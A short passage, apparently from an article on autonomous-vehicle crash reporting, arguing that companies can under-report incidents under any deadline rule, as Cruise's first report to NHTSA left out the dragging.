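Under any of these rules, the company still writes the report. Managers worried about the share price could decide that an event doesn't meet the definition, or report it but leave out the worst part. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging, would easily have met today's five-day deadline.
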